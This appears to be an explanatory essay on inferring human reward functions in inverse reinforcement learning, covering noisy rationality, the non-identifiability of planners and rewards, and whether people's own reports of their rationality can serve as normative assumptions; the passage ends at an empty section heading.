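# Inferring human reward functions from stated or self-assessed rationality

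## Why does learning what a person wants require knowing how rational they are?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives numerical scores to states of the world and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Good reward functions are hard to write, so around 2000 researchers began to start with the behaviour of someone who already has goals and look for the reward function that explains it. Economists had a version of this idea long before, called revealed preference, which derives people's preferences from their choices by assuming that they choose rationally.

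People make mistakes, and to an observer a mistake looks just like a preference for its outcome. Anyone who wants to infer goals from behaviour therefore needs some account of where the person goes wrong. People offer such accounts freely ("that was a mistake", "I was being impulsive", "I'm hopeless with money"), and a learning system might be able to use them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows why the system needs this kind of information, since behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their errors, even if the system favours simple explanations.

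### One morning, several explanations

Suppose Maya sets her alarm for 6.30 so that she can run before work. From Monday to Friday she switches it off and goes back to sleep. On Saturday she gets up and runs. Her policy, π, describes what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, R, gives a score to running, sleeping, arriving late and so on. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner", p, for the more or less rational process that turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all of Maya's biases and lapses of memory or foresight.

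*Human irrationality* (2021) models different kinds of planners by changing one part at a time of the calculation a perfectly rational agent would make. Putting less weight on future rewards makes the planner short-sighted. Distorting its beliefs about the consequences of actions makes it optimistic or gives it an illusion of control. Applying a nonlinear scale to rewards before planning can produce loss aversion.

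At least two accounts of Maya fit her six mornings equally well. She may prefer sleep to running on workdays and plan flawlessly, or she may prefer running every day but plan short-sightedly, giving too much weight to the next half-hour in bed whenever work lies ahead. A program built to help her should mute the alarm if the first account is true and move it across the room if the second is.

### Noisy rationality, the usual way out

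Most working systems deal with the problem by assuming a planner. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people take better options more often than worse ones but slip at random. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the formula:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × R(option))

The model calculates the probability that a person chooses an option by taking the exponential of that option's reward times β, then dividing by the sum of these exponentials for all available options. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), choice is completely random at β = 0 and becomes deterministic and optimal as β goes to infinity. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard model in reinforcement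 learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons between answers. Developers typically use the same β for all annotators and all comparisons.

If all we know about a person is that their choices are good enough on average, the formula is a reasonable choice because it gives the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds no further assumption. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* therefore treats noisy rationality as equivalent to satisficing, one kind of bounded rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) disagrees, because a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to choose with exactly these probabilities, which is inconsistent with having limited cognitive powers. The two positions are compatible if the formula only summarizes what people choose and not how they choose it, but then it doesn't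 explain why Maya stays in bed.

Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose Maya is less regular than described above, and stays in bed on 73 weekdays out of 100. With two options the formula becomes

P(bed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(bed) − R(run)]))

and 73% corresponds to β × [R(bed) − R(run)] ≈ 1. A reward gap of 1 with β = 1 fits, and so does a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. Behaviour fixes only the product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point in general terms (a demonstrator with a different level of randomness is equivalent to one with a rescaled reward), and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that β is not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine it uniquely, unless the researcher has some known reward function to calibrate against. For one person in one setting this hardly matters, since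 rescaling a reward function leaves the order of preferences alone. It matters more when a system pools people, or situations, whose reliability differs.

The sign is a more serious problem. Because β cannot fall below zero, the model always assigns the higher reward to whichever option Maya takes more often. It allows for random slips but not for a mistake she makes on most days, so it infers that a person who regularly fails at something wants to fail. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) collects the theoretical results on this. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that the noisy-rationality assumption leads to the right optimal behaviour only if the person takes the best action most often. Other researchers found that when actions are continuous, tiny errors in the assumed planner can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

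Horter and colleagues try to repair the model by letting β vary between judgements. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's answer, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. In tests with simulated annotators who favoured the biased answer three times out of four, the resulting model still chose the unbiased answer more often than an ordinarily trained model did. Their β never goes negative, so a suspect judgement loses weight but never becomes evidence for the option the annotator rejected. The method works on this data because a quarter of the labels were sound and kept their full weight. The information about which judgements are suspect comes from the language model rather than from the choices themselves.

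### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the learner does not assume a particular planner, meaning any function from reward functions to policies. They make the learner's position as favourable as they can by giving it complete knowledge of the world's dynamics and the person's policy π, so no further observation could teach it anything. Reward functions take values between −1 and 1, and policies are deterministic. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

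Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner that produces π when given R. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for any R. So if nothing constrains the planner, what Maya does in the mornings is consistent with her loving running, hating it, or wanting something unrelated to it.

By a companion to the theorem, any planner capable of producing π does so under some reward function. We can therefore learn about the planner or the reward from π only by fixing the other. Economists do this when they can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis servers in which the researchers treat the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it). With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can then recover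 what the players believe about their own serves. For a person's life as a whole, we have no such known reward.

Three compatible pairs deserve names, because they exist for every policy and nobody would accept them as a description of a person.

- The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0). The reward function is zero everywhere and the planner outputs π regardless. Maya wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
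- The greedy pair, (p_g, R_π). The reward function gives 1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Maya wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs.
- The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), the greedy pair with both signs reversed. Maya hates everything she does, and her planner unfailingly picks the worst option.

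The last of these is one case of a general trick. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too. Even the best account of Maya that a wise friend could give has a counterpart in which she wants the opposite and gets everything exactly wrong, and which predicts every action just as well.

More data can resolve some kinds of ambiguity in reward inference. The paper on discrete choice notes that a reward function equal to the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities, a close relative of the greedy pair, always fits their choices in a single environment perfectly. But reward functions that agree in one environment may predict different behaviour in another, so experiments can tell some of them apart. This requires knowing the planner. Here π already covers every situation and the competing pairs agree in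 all of them, so more data can't tell them apart.

The loss from a machine acting on its guess about a person's reward function can be measured as technical regret, which is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its technical regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function. If every reward function remains possible, the machine therefore cannot guarantee a regret below that level by choosing a cautious policy.

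A toy case shows that the difficulty does not come from human messiness. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, imagines an agent that presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X, presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. That is its entire program. It may be an agent that likes button 0 and suffers coercion whenever someone presses X. It may like button 1, with X as a release from an irksome duty. Or X may switch its tastes, and it does what it likes throughout. The program is in full view and does not settle the matter. (A poker example in the paper suggests that an agent's inner workings can hint at its motives, provided that an observer already knows what the inner parts mean.)

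### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists often face this kind of ambiguity. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and researchers pick a simple one. It would be reasonable to expect the same preference for simplicity to rule out the absurd pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any compatible pair into π, so π is hardly more complex than the simplest such pair. Another short instruction builds each absurd pair from π. For the indifferent pair, it amounts to "ignore the input, return π, and attach a reward of zero". For the greedy pair, it is "score 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0, and take the maximum". Each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant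 more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The same reasoning covers the twin with both signs reversed, which adds only two minus signs to the original.

The proof assumes a suitable programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. One could design a language in which the sensible account of Maya is the single symbol 0 and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The proof therefore covers only languages in which a handful of operations (negating, taking a maximum, applying a function) have short programs. Nearly every language in use qualifies, though what makes a language "reasonable" in general is an old open problem. Adding running time to the measure does not seem to help either, but the proof of this is only sketched and needs an extra assumption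 for two of the three absurd pairs. Rohin Shah, who edited the series in which Armstrong's post reappeared, cautions that the main proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive about the regularisation techniques that engineers use to keep their models simple.

Simplicity actively favours the wrong answer only if the sensible pair of planner and reward function is clearly more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is but don't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would come close to solving the whole problem. They give three reasons for the conjecture. First, a sensible pair has to include a vast amount of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify how much, for whom, and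 why the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, so any account involves choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method for a very long time without finding one.

A critic can accept every theorem and still object that the complexity of the sensible pair proves nothing by itself, because human behaviour is complicated too. The relevant comparison is with the shortest program that generates the behaviour. If that program consists of a person's real goals and real planning flaws, a search for the simplest account will find them before it finds the absurd pairs, which are then slightly longer. A slight difference may be enough, because under the usual simplicity prior every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so twenty extra bits make it about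 a million times less likely. The critic can add that in physics, too, one can always construct a silly theory whose only law is that exactly the observed events occur, and nobody gives up on simplicity in physics for that reason.

The critic is right that the conjecture remains open, but it still seems more likely true than false. The shortest program for a person's behaviour probably resembles a brain, and there is little reason to expect a brain to divide neatly into a part that holds the goals and a part that causes errors in pursuing them. The comparison with physics is also less close than it looks. Predicting every event, including the results of experiments never performed, would achieve most of what physics is for, but a learner that could predict everything Maya does would still have to work out which of her actions she would rather not have taken.

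### Normative assumptions

A complete record of Maya's behaviour doesn't show which of her actions were mistakes. Any subset of her five weekday mornings could be mistakes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 ways to mark up the week, from "she got what she wanted every day" to "she failed every day". Each marking corresponds to a planner-reward pair, and all 32 pairs predict the same five mornings, so picking one takes five bits that the record does not contain. In general, a reward function and a set of biases together determine both the behaviour and how far each action falls short, so they carry more information than the behaviour alone. The absurd pairs are short to describe because they add almost no information about how far each action falls short. Technical regret is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

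The extra information has to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which favour one planner-reward pair over another when both predict the same behaviour. Observing behaviour cannot confirm or refute these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In probabilistic terms, a learner needs a prior over planners to compute how likely some behaviour is under a given reward function.

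People often make such assumptions and agree on them. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post on how people tell biases from values, discusses anchoring, the effect behind the social security numbers. Practically everyone calls anchoring a bias, and no one proposes that people value paying prices close to numbers they have recently heard. If the seller insults or flatters the buyer and the price shifts by the same amount, the shift looks less like an error. If the exchange is also broadcast to the world, the shift looks quite rational. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, but people judge it differently because of their views about what should matter to a buyer. The post reports no experiment, but the intuition is easy to share. The assumption is about which features of a situation are irrelevant, and much of what people call rationality is a theory of this kind.

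One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a learner would need very few such assumptions. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out the accounts with reversed signs. Armstrong replied that one bit of information is enough to reject any particular reward function, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all amounts to writing in the right one by hand. The sandwich also rules out the reversed account only if one already grants that the commenter did not want to be stabbed, and that information comes from the commenter himself.

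### What people can report about their own rationality

Self-assessed rationality, a person's own judgement of how rational they are, is a natural candidate for a normative assumption. A learner could assume that people are right about their own errors, or right often enough, and use those judgements to choose among the pairs of reward function and planner that fit their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann propose something similar, building on the fact that humans judge one another irrational and often agree in those judgements. But such judgements take several forms, and a learner would have to treat them differently.

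Maya might give a general rating, such as "I have no discipline in the mornings" or a four out of ten on a questionnaire. This covers hundreds of choices without identifying which ones were mistakes. She might instead judge a single choice. "I should have got up on Tuesday" marks one action as wrong but leaves open whether she should have got up on Wednesday. She might also name a bias, as in "I was being impulsive", which suggests a cause for the mistake, based on whatever psychology she has picked up.

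Felt regret is the feeling or statement that one should have acted otherwise. It has little to do with technical regret, which nobody can calculate without already knowing the reward function. When Maya says "I wish I'd gone running," she may regret staying in bed on Tuesday because Tuesday turned out sunny and Wednesday rainy, even though her choice was reasonable given the forecast. Or she may regret the decision itself, because she knew as she reached for the alarm that she would wish she hadn't. *Normative assumptions* treats only the second kind, regret about one's own action rather than its outcome, as a sign that people see themselves as partly irrational.

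Unlike the other reports, a person can give a confidence report at the moment of choice, before any consequence arrives. Confidence also comes in degrees. At 6.30 Maya may be 90% sure that another hour of sleep is the better option, but by nine o'clock she may regret sleeping in. If asked, she may also rate herself a fairly sensible person overall. A learner can't determine from her behaviour which of these three reports to believe.

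Armstrong and Mindermann considered relying on the person's own view of their rationality, but rejected the idea. They cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one side. They also cite surveys in which the order of the questions altered what people reported about their own values, and evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. They argue that how someone divides behaviour into goals and errors depends on their culture, personality and past, and on how the question was put to them. A learner therefore cannot simply adopt a person's assessment of their own rationality, because it is "subject to change and re-interpretation depending on their possible histories".

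## What would an accurate statement about one's own rationality add?

Armstrong and Mindermann rejected people's judgements of their own rationality as too changeable. But even a true judgement might be too vague to use, or provide less information than a learner needs. How often people judge their own rationality correctly only matters if a correct judgement would be useful.

### Cake, fruit and an impulse

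Maya eats in a canteen that offers cake and fruit, and she takes the cake 73% of the time. As with her alarm, the odds of 73 to 27 have a natural logarithm of about 1. Noisy rationality sets this number, the log-odds, equal to β times the reward gap, R(cake) − R(fruit). Now let her planner contain a bias as well: an impulse that pulls her towards cake at the counter and is no part of what she wants. In the same units as reward, the impulse adds to the gap:

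log-odds of cake = β × (gap + impulse) = 1

gap = 1/β − impulse

| β | Impulse | Gap | What Maya prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | cake |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | cake |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | fruit |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | cake |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | fruit |

With β = 1 and an impulse of 0.5, Maya still prefers cake by 0.5. If she accurately reports an impulse of 1.5, she prefers fruit by 0.5 and goes against her preference at most lunches. A learner that assumes plain noisy rationality can never reach that conclusion. If β is negative, Maya tends to pick whatever she wants less, so each choice of cake is evidence that she prefers fruit.

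The size of the impulse isn't enough to determine which option the person prefers. With an impulse of 1.5 toward cake, someone who chooses cake 73% of the time prefers fruit if β = 1 but cake if β = 0.5, because a less reliable chooser needs a stronger total pull to reach 73%.

People don't feel an impulse as a number like 1.5, so Maya might find it easier to say how often she would take cake without the impulse. The log-odds would then be β × gap, which gives 62% cake in the second row of the table and 38% in the third. If she says "I'd have fruit most days if I weren't so impulsive", the learner can infer that she prefers fruit, provided that β is positive, without knowing how large β is. "I'm impulsive about cake" may be just as true, but it fits both rows, so the learner can't use it to work out which dish she prefers.

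A rough report can be good enough. If the learner has the correct β and Maya's stated impulse is off by 0.2, the inferred gap is also off by 0.2. The learner can then pick the wrong dish only if the true gap was below 0.2, so its technical regret is at most 0.2 per lunch. If the learner has the sign of β wrong, its regret has no such limit and is largest when she most strongly prefers one dish.

### What a known planner leaves open

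Lunch in this example has no later consequences, but most choices do. When they do, even a learner that knows exactly how someone plans can't work out everything they want. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for a person who plans ahead with noisy rationality. The learner in the proof lacks only the reward function. It knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and it knows the person's complete policy, which gives every action some chance of occurring. It also knows the noise parameter λ, which corresponds to 1/β, and the discount factor γ, which is the weight the person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now.

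Now assign any number v(s) you like to each state s. Exactly one reward function makes the observed policy optimal for this planner and makes v(s) the value of being in state s, meaning the total the person can expect from there onwards:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. If there is only one state, the single free number is a constant added to every option. It doesn't change any preference, so the gap between cake and fruit is identifiable.

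The difference in reward between eating cake and eating fruit is no longer identifiable once lunch affects the afternoon. Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and Maya has no impulse to correct for. If she values the afternoons that follow cake at 1 less than those that follow fruit, eating cake must itself be worth 1.9 more than eating fruit to explain the 73%. If she values them at 2 more, eating cake is itself worth 0.8 less. A program that serves her lunch in the same canteen can use either account, because both lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when the canteen introduces a cake that doesn't make people sleepy.

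*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. For fixed starting conditions and dynamics, potential shaping (a bonus the person gets for reaching a state and loses on leaving it) and the rewards of situations that never arise remain undetermined.

Cao and colleagues also show that a learner can usually identify a reward function up to a constant if it observes policies for that reward function under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have different effects. Comparing the two policies gives one linear equation for each state and action, with the two sets of state values as unknowns. The environments must differ enough for these equations to determine at least one set of values up to a constant, a condition Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing". If the environments barely differ, small errors in the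 estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

For her self-assessment to stand in for the known planner, Maya would have to report her noise level and discount factor accurately, and be right that nothing else affects how she plans. That is a lot to ask, but with a known planner, two suitable environments are enough to infer the reward function, whereas without one, even complete data from every environment doesn't rule out any reward function.

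Being able to say "I'm perfectly rational" would help less than being able to state a finite β. If Maya were perfectly rational and always took the cake, the reward gap could be any positive number, whereas if she took it 73% of the time with a known β of 1, the gap would have to be 1. Lawrence Chan and colleagues prove in *Human irrationality* that in some simple choice problems, a rational person's policy carries no information about their reward function, while a noisily rational person's policy reveals it completely.

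Their simulations extend the point to biases. In a driving task with four possible reward functions, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. A learner that knew each driver's planning horizon removed about half of its uncertainty about the reward function by watching the short-sighted driver, and almost none by watching the far-sighted one. In randomly generated environments, every bias they tried except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, for at least one strength of the bias.

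Some true statements about one's own rationality, such as "I learn from my mistakes", reveal less about one's preferences than they seem to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose average regret, in the technical sense, shrinks towards zero over time. Knowing this is generally not enough to recover the person's full preferences, because someone can become good at choosing without ever showing how they rank the inferior options.

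### The sword and the iPhone

A person's statement may also concern the reward function directly and leave the planner open. Armstrong works through a small case in *Normative assumptions*. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and then says "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person says "happy" after a sword and "unhappy" after an iPhone. The reward function has four weights, any of which may be negative:

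- a, for getting the sword rather than the iPhone
- b, for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift
- c, an extra weight on saying "happy" after a sword
- d, an extra weight on saying "happy" after an iPhone

Armstrong at first treats the words as bare actions with no meaning, and he allows only two planners, p, which is fully rational, and −p, which is fully anti-rational. A rational speaker behaves as described if b + c ≥ 0 and b + d ≤ 0. For an anti-rational speaker both inequalities point the other way. The behaviour puts no limit on a, since the person has no influence over which gift arrives. Leaving aside ties, four kinds of account fit:

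| Planner | Wants | Is trying to | Fits "stated regret is accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | sword | tell the truth | yes |
| rational | iPhone | lie | no |
| anti-rational | sword | lie, and fails | yes |
| anti-rational | iPhone | tell the truth, and fails | no |

The normative assumption "stated regret is accurate" requires a ≥ 0, which rules out both accounts in which the person wants the iPhone. It does not rule out the failed liar, because it only requires the person's words to match their taste in gifts, and the failed liar's words do match, though by accident.

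To rule out the failed liar, Armstrong gives the person some control over which gift arrives. Someone who claims afterward to have wanted the sword looks rational if they tried to get it and anti-rational if they avoided it. But the person now makes two decisions, so one can still defend the failed liar by proposing a planner that is rational about obtaining gifts and anti-rational about speaking.

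Here a preference for simplicity becomes useful. Suppose we extend the experiment to ten kinds of decision. A planner might be rational or anti-rational about each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Only two of these are uniform, and the rest need extra instructions to list their exceptions. Simplicity alone doesn't favor either uniform planner, because each is the other with its sign reversed. But if the person's statements are accurate and the person consistently acts to get what they say they want, the uniformly anti-rational planner no longer fits, and the uniformly rational one is the simplest that does. The normative assumption determines the sign, and simplicity lets us extend it to decisions the person has said nothing about.

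Armstrong himself is lukewarm about the assumption. The recipient may be talking to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed over the present, in which case "I'm happy with my gift" is weak evidence that they like swords. If the assumption holds only in some contexts, someone has to specify which ones, and a long list of exceptions would make it lose the advantage of simplicity. He suggests asking people how far to trust particular expressions of regret, but then their answers have to be accurate. A commenter adds that if someone regretted every choice they made, their regret would carry no information about their preferences.

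### A short assumption and a long reward function

A normative assumption may seem to need as much complexity as the reward function it selects, because the information that picks out that function has to come from somewhere. Armstrong came close to this view in his reply to the commenter who brought up the sandwich.

But an assumption can be short if it specifies where the learner should look. For example, a robot's program might contain one component that scores possible histories and another that uses the scores to choose actions. The rule "find the component that does the scoring and return it" is only a line or two long, but it recovers the robot's reward function even if that function is a million lines long. No procedure can recognise such components in every possible program, but one can do so in many. The rule can be short because the robot already contains the reward function, so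 the rule only has to specify which part of the robot to count as its goals.

This rule would find nothing in a human brain. "When Maya calls a choice a mistake, it was one" is a rule of the same kind and may do better. Together with a yes or no from Maya about each weekday morning, it supplies the five bits missing from the record of her week, and it would work equally well for a lifetime of mornings. But the rule stays short only as long as it needs few exceptions, which is the same problem Armstrong met with the gifts.

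### How wrong can the statement be?

Ideally, a small error in Maya's account of her planner would cause only a small error in the inferred reward function, but that depends on which part of the account is wrong.

A learner could find out from an accurate statement what kind of bias a person has. In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues compared a learner that knew the simulated person's bias with one that assumed noisy rationality. The second sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid of squares walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, so real evidence makes it more confident of something false.

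However, approximate knowledge was still useful. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another (a fixed horizon for a steep discount) was also tolerable. This is encouraging for self-assessment, since people do say "I don't think far enough ahead", while almost nobody could state their discount factor. The evidence comes only from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that experimenters studying real people would have no independent access to the true reward functions, and would have to trust either a model of people's biases or people's own reports.

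More general guarantees are harder to obtain. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts from a worst case with continuous actions. For any finite record of someone's behaviour, one can invent a person who acts almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but who, if they have one particular reward function, is enormously more likely to take precisely the recorded actions. The learner then infers a reward function that is far from the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan acknowledge that this person is contrived, since their odd behaviour has to coincide with whatever the learner recorded.

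The paper then rules out such people with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions. More accurate models of people therefore lower the bound on the error.

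Hong and colleagues checked this on grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, including a version with ten human players. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When the assumed planner matched their real behaviour more closely, the inferred position of the landing pad was more accurate. Hong and colleagues did not find that small errors in the model caused terrible errors in the reward. But they warn that someone who relies on the bound where its condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong answer without noticing.

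*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. For a very wide range of planners, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or about the effects of actions can lead to a large error in the reward. This is because of potential shaping. A bonus of 1,000 for entering a state makes no difference to what a person does if it is taken back, with the right discount, when they leave. If the person's discount factor is 0.99 but the learner believes it is 0.98, the bonus and its removal no longer cancel, and a reward of 10 is left over. The bonus can be arbitrarily large, so the discrepancy can be too.

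The two papers don't really contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one setting of the reward parameters fits the behaviour best, which rules out the troublesome bonuses. This is reasonable for a learner that is inferring the position of a landing pad. But if the learner is inferring everything a person values, with no prior limit on the form of the answer, the more pessimistic result seems more accurate, and a true but rounded statement about how far ahead someone looks would not be safe to rely on.

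*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that inference with noisy rationality tolerates any error in β, as long as the assumed value is positive. This holds if the learner has the person's whole policy and noise is the person's only imperfection. In the cake example, Maya also had an impulse, measured in reward units, and halving β changed which dish was inferred to be her favourite.

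With only a few observations, β matters even without an impulse. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose Maya once picks something worth 2 less to her than the best option. If the learner assumes β = 1, her true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most e⁻², or about 0.14. If it assumes β = 5, the limit is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so this one choice nearly rules out her true reward function. Underestimating β makes the learner slower to settle on a reward function, but if Maya never slips, her true one remains among the best-fitting whatever β the learner assumes. It is therefore safer for a learner to rely on someone who understates their own rationality than on someone who overstates it.

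Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from behavior rather than self-reports, by giving people a known goal and fitting β to how well they pursued it. In a study with seven users, this improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations that used deliberately slippery controls. It made no difference for simple comparisons, which the users got nearly right. In simulations, a fitted β partly compensated for short-sightedness but not for optimism. Even where it helped, a learner with the true model of the bias often did much better. A single rating of overall rationality, such as Maya's four out of ten, can't replace that model because it doesn't identify the bias.

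A learner can also use different rationality values for different parts of a person's behavior. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and gives each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, β. When the robot infers that a person wasn't attending to a feature, it uses a low β for that feature and a high β for the others. It then asks for more demonstrations and models those with separate β values. The person might naturally say "I wasn't thinking about that" in this situation, and a learner could use that statement directly.

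When Maya judges whether a single choice was a mistake, the amount of information she supplies depends on her accuracy. Suppose that before she answers, the learner assigns a 50% probability to her choice on a given morning being a mistake. If her yes-or-no answers are always right, each supplies one bit. If she is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, each supplies 0.53 bits. At 75% each supplies only 0.19 bits, and at 50% none. At 10% each supplies 0.53 bits again, because a learner with an accurate estimate of her error rate can reverse her answers.

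The experiments by Horter and colleagues show much the same pattern with a language model as the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Where the judge's verdicts were systematically wrong, the researchers reversed them after checking 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias. They could tell which verdicts to reverse because every question had a correct answer to check against, but nobody has an answer key for Maya's mornings.

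### Learning the biases from data

Perhaps we don't need Maya's account at all. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and researchers have tried to improve them both by adding knowledge about people by hand and by learning the model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), training a neural network to imitate the planner and hoping it would pick up any biases the planner had.

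Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The behaviour fits a student who underestimated the work, as most of us would guess, but it fits just as well a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

Since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. But reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward still predicts the same behaviour, so they needed to assume either that the person is close to optimal, in which case training can start from a network that imitates an optimal planner, or that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

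They tested these versions on simulated people with various biases in grid worlds, and measured how much of the possible reward a machine would obtain by pursuing the inferred reward function. With 7,000 examples in which the rewards were known, the machine obtained 89.5% on average. With no known rewards but a near-optimal starting point, it obtained 86.4%. The same kind of network did worse if it assumed noisy rationality (79.7%) or perfect rationality (67.0%).

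Without the near-optimal starting point, the machine obtained just 2.6%. Yet when the simulated person was optimal, the planner and reward function inferred without it predicted the person's actions in new grids with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the version that used it. Leaving out the starting point therefore improved predictions of what the person would do, even though the inferred reward function captured almost nothing of what they wanted.

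Learning from data also reduced the reward obtained, because the network only approximates planning. For an optimal simulated person, a learner with an exact model of the planner obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, while the networks obtained about 87%. The paper concludes that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases, at least with the networks of the time. Better networks could reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for assumptions.

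A person could state both of the further assumptions to the learner. "I'm usually fairly good at getting what I want" is a very coarse self-assessment that expresses the assumption of near-optimality. "I was trying to finish by Friday" provides a known reward for one task. If such statements are true, the learner can use data to fill in much of the detail about biases the person never noticed.

The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is harder to replace. Shah and colleagues think it is reasonable for variations on one task, but they expect people to have different biases in different tasks. A model of how the student plans, learned from a hundred missed deadlines, may have little to do with how the student chooses lunch.

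## How well do people know their own errors?

How much a learner gains from Maya's judgments of her own choices depends on how often she is right, which depends on what the learner asks. She may know why she took the cake (it looked fresh and she was hungry), that taking it was a mistake, or how big the mistake was. The size of the mistake can mean either how strong the impulse was or how much she lost by giving in.

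People can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a man who always rents the cheapest flat may be able to describe exactly how he chooses without suspecting that it is a bad way to choose, and a woman who knows she took the wrong job may have no idea why she took it. A learner most needs the size of the error, because the same choice to eat cake can imply opposite preferences depending on how strong the impulse was.

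### Reasons for a choice

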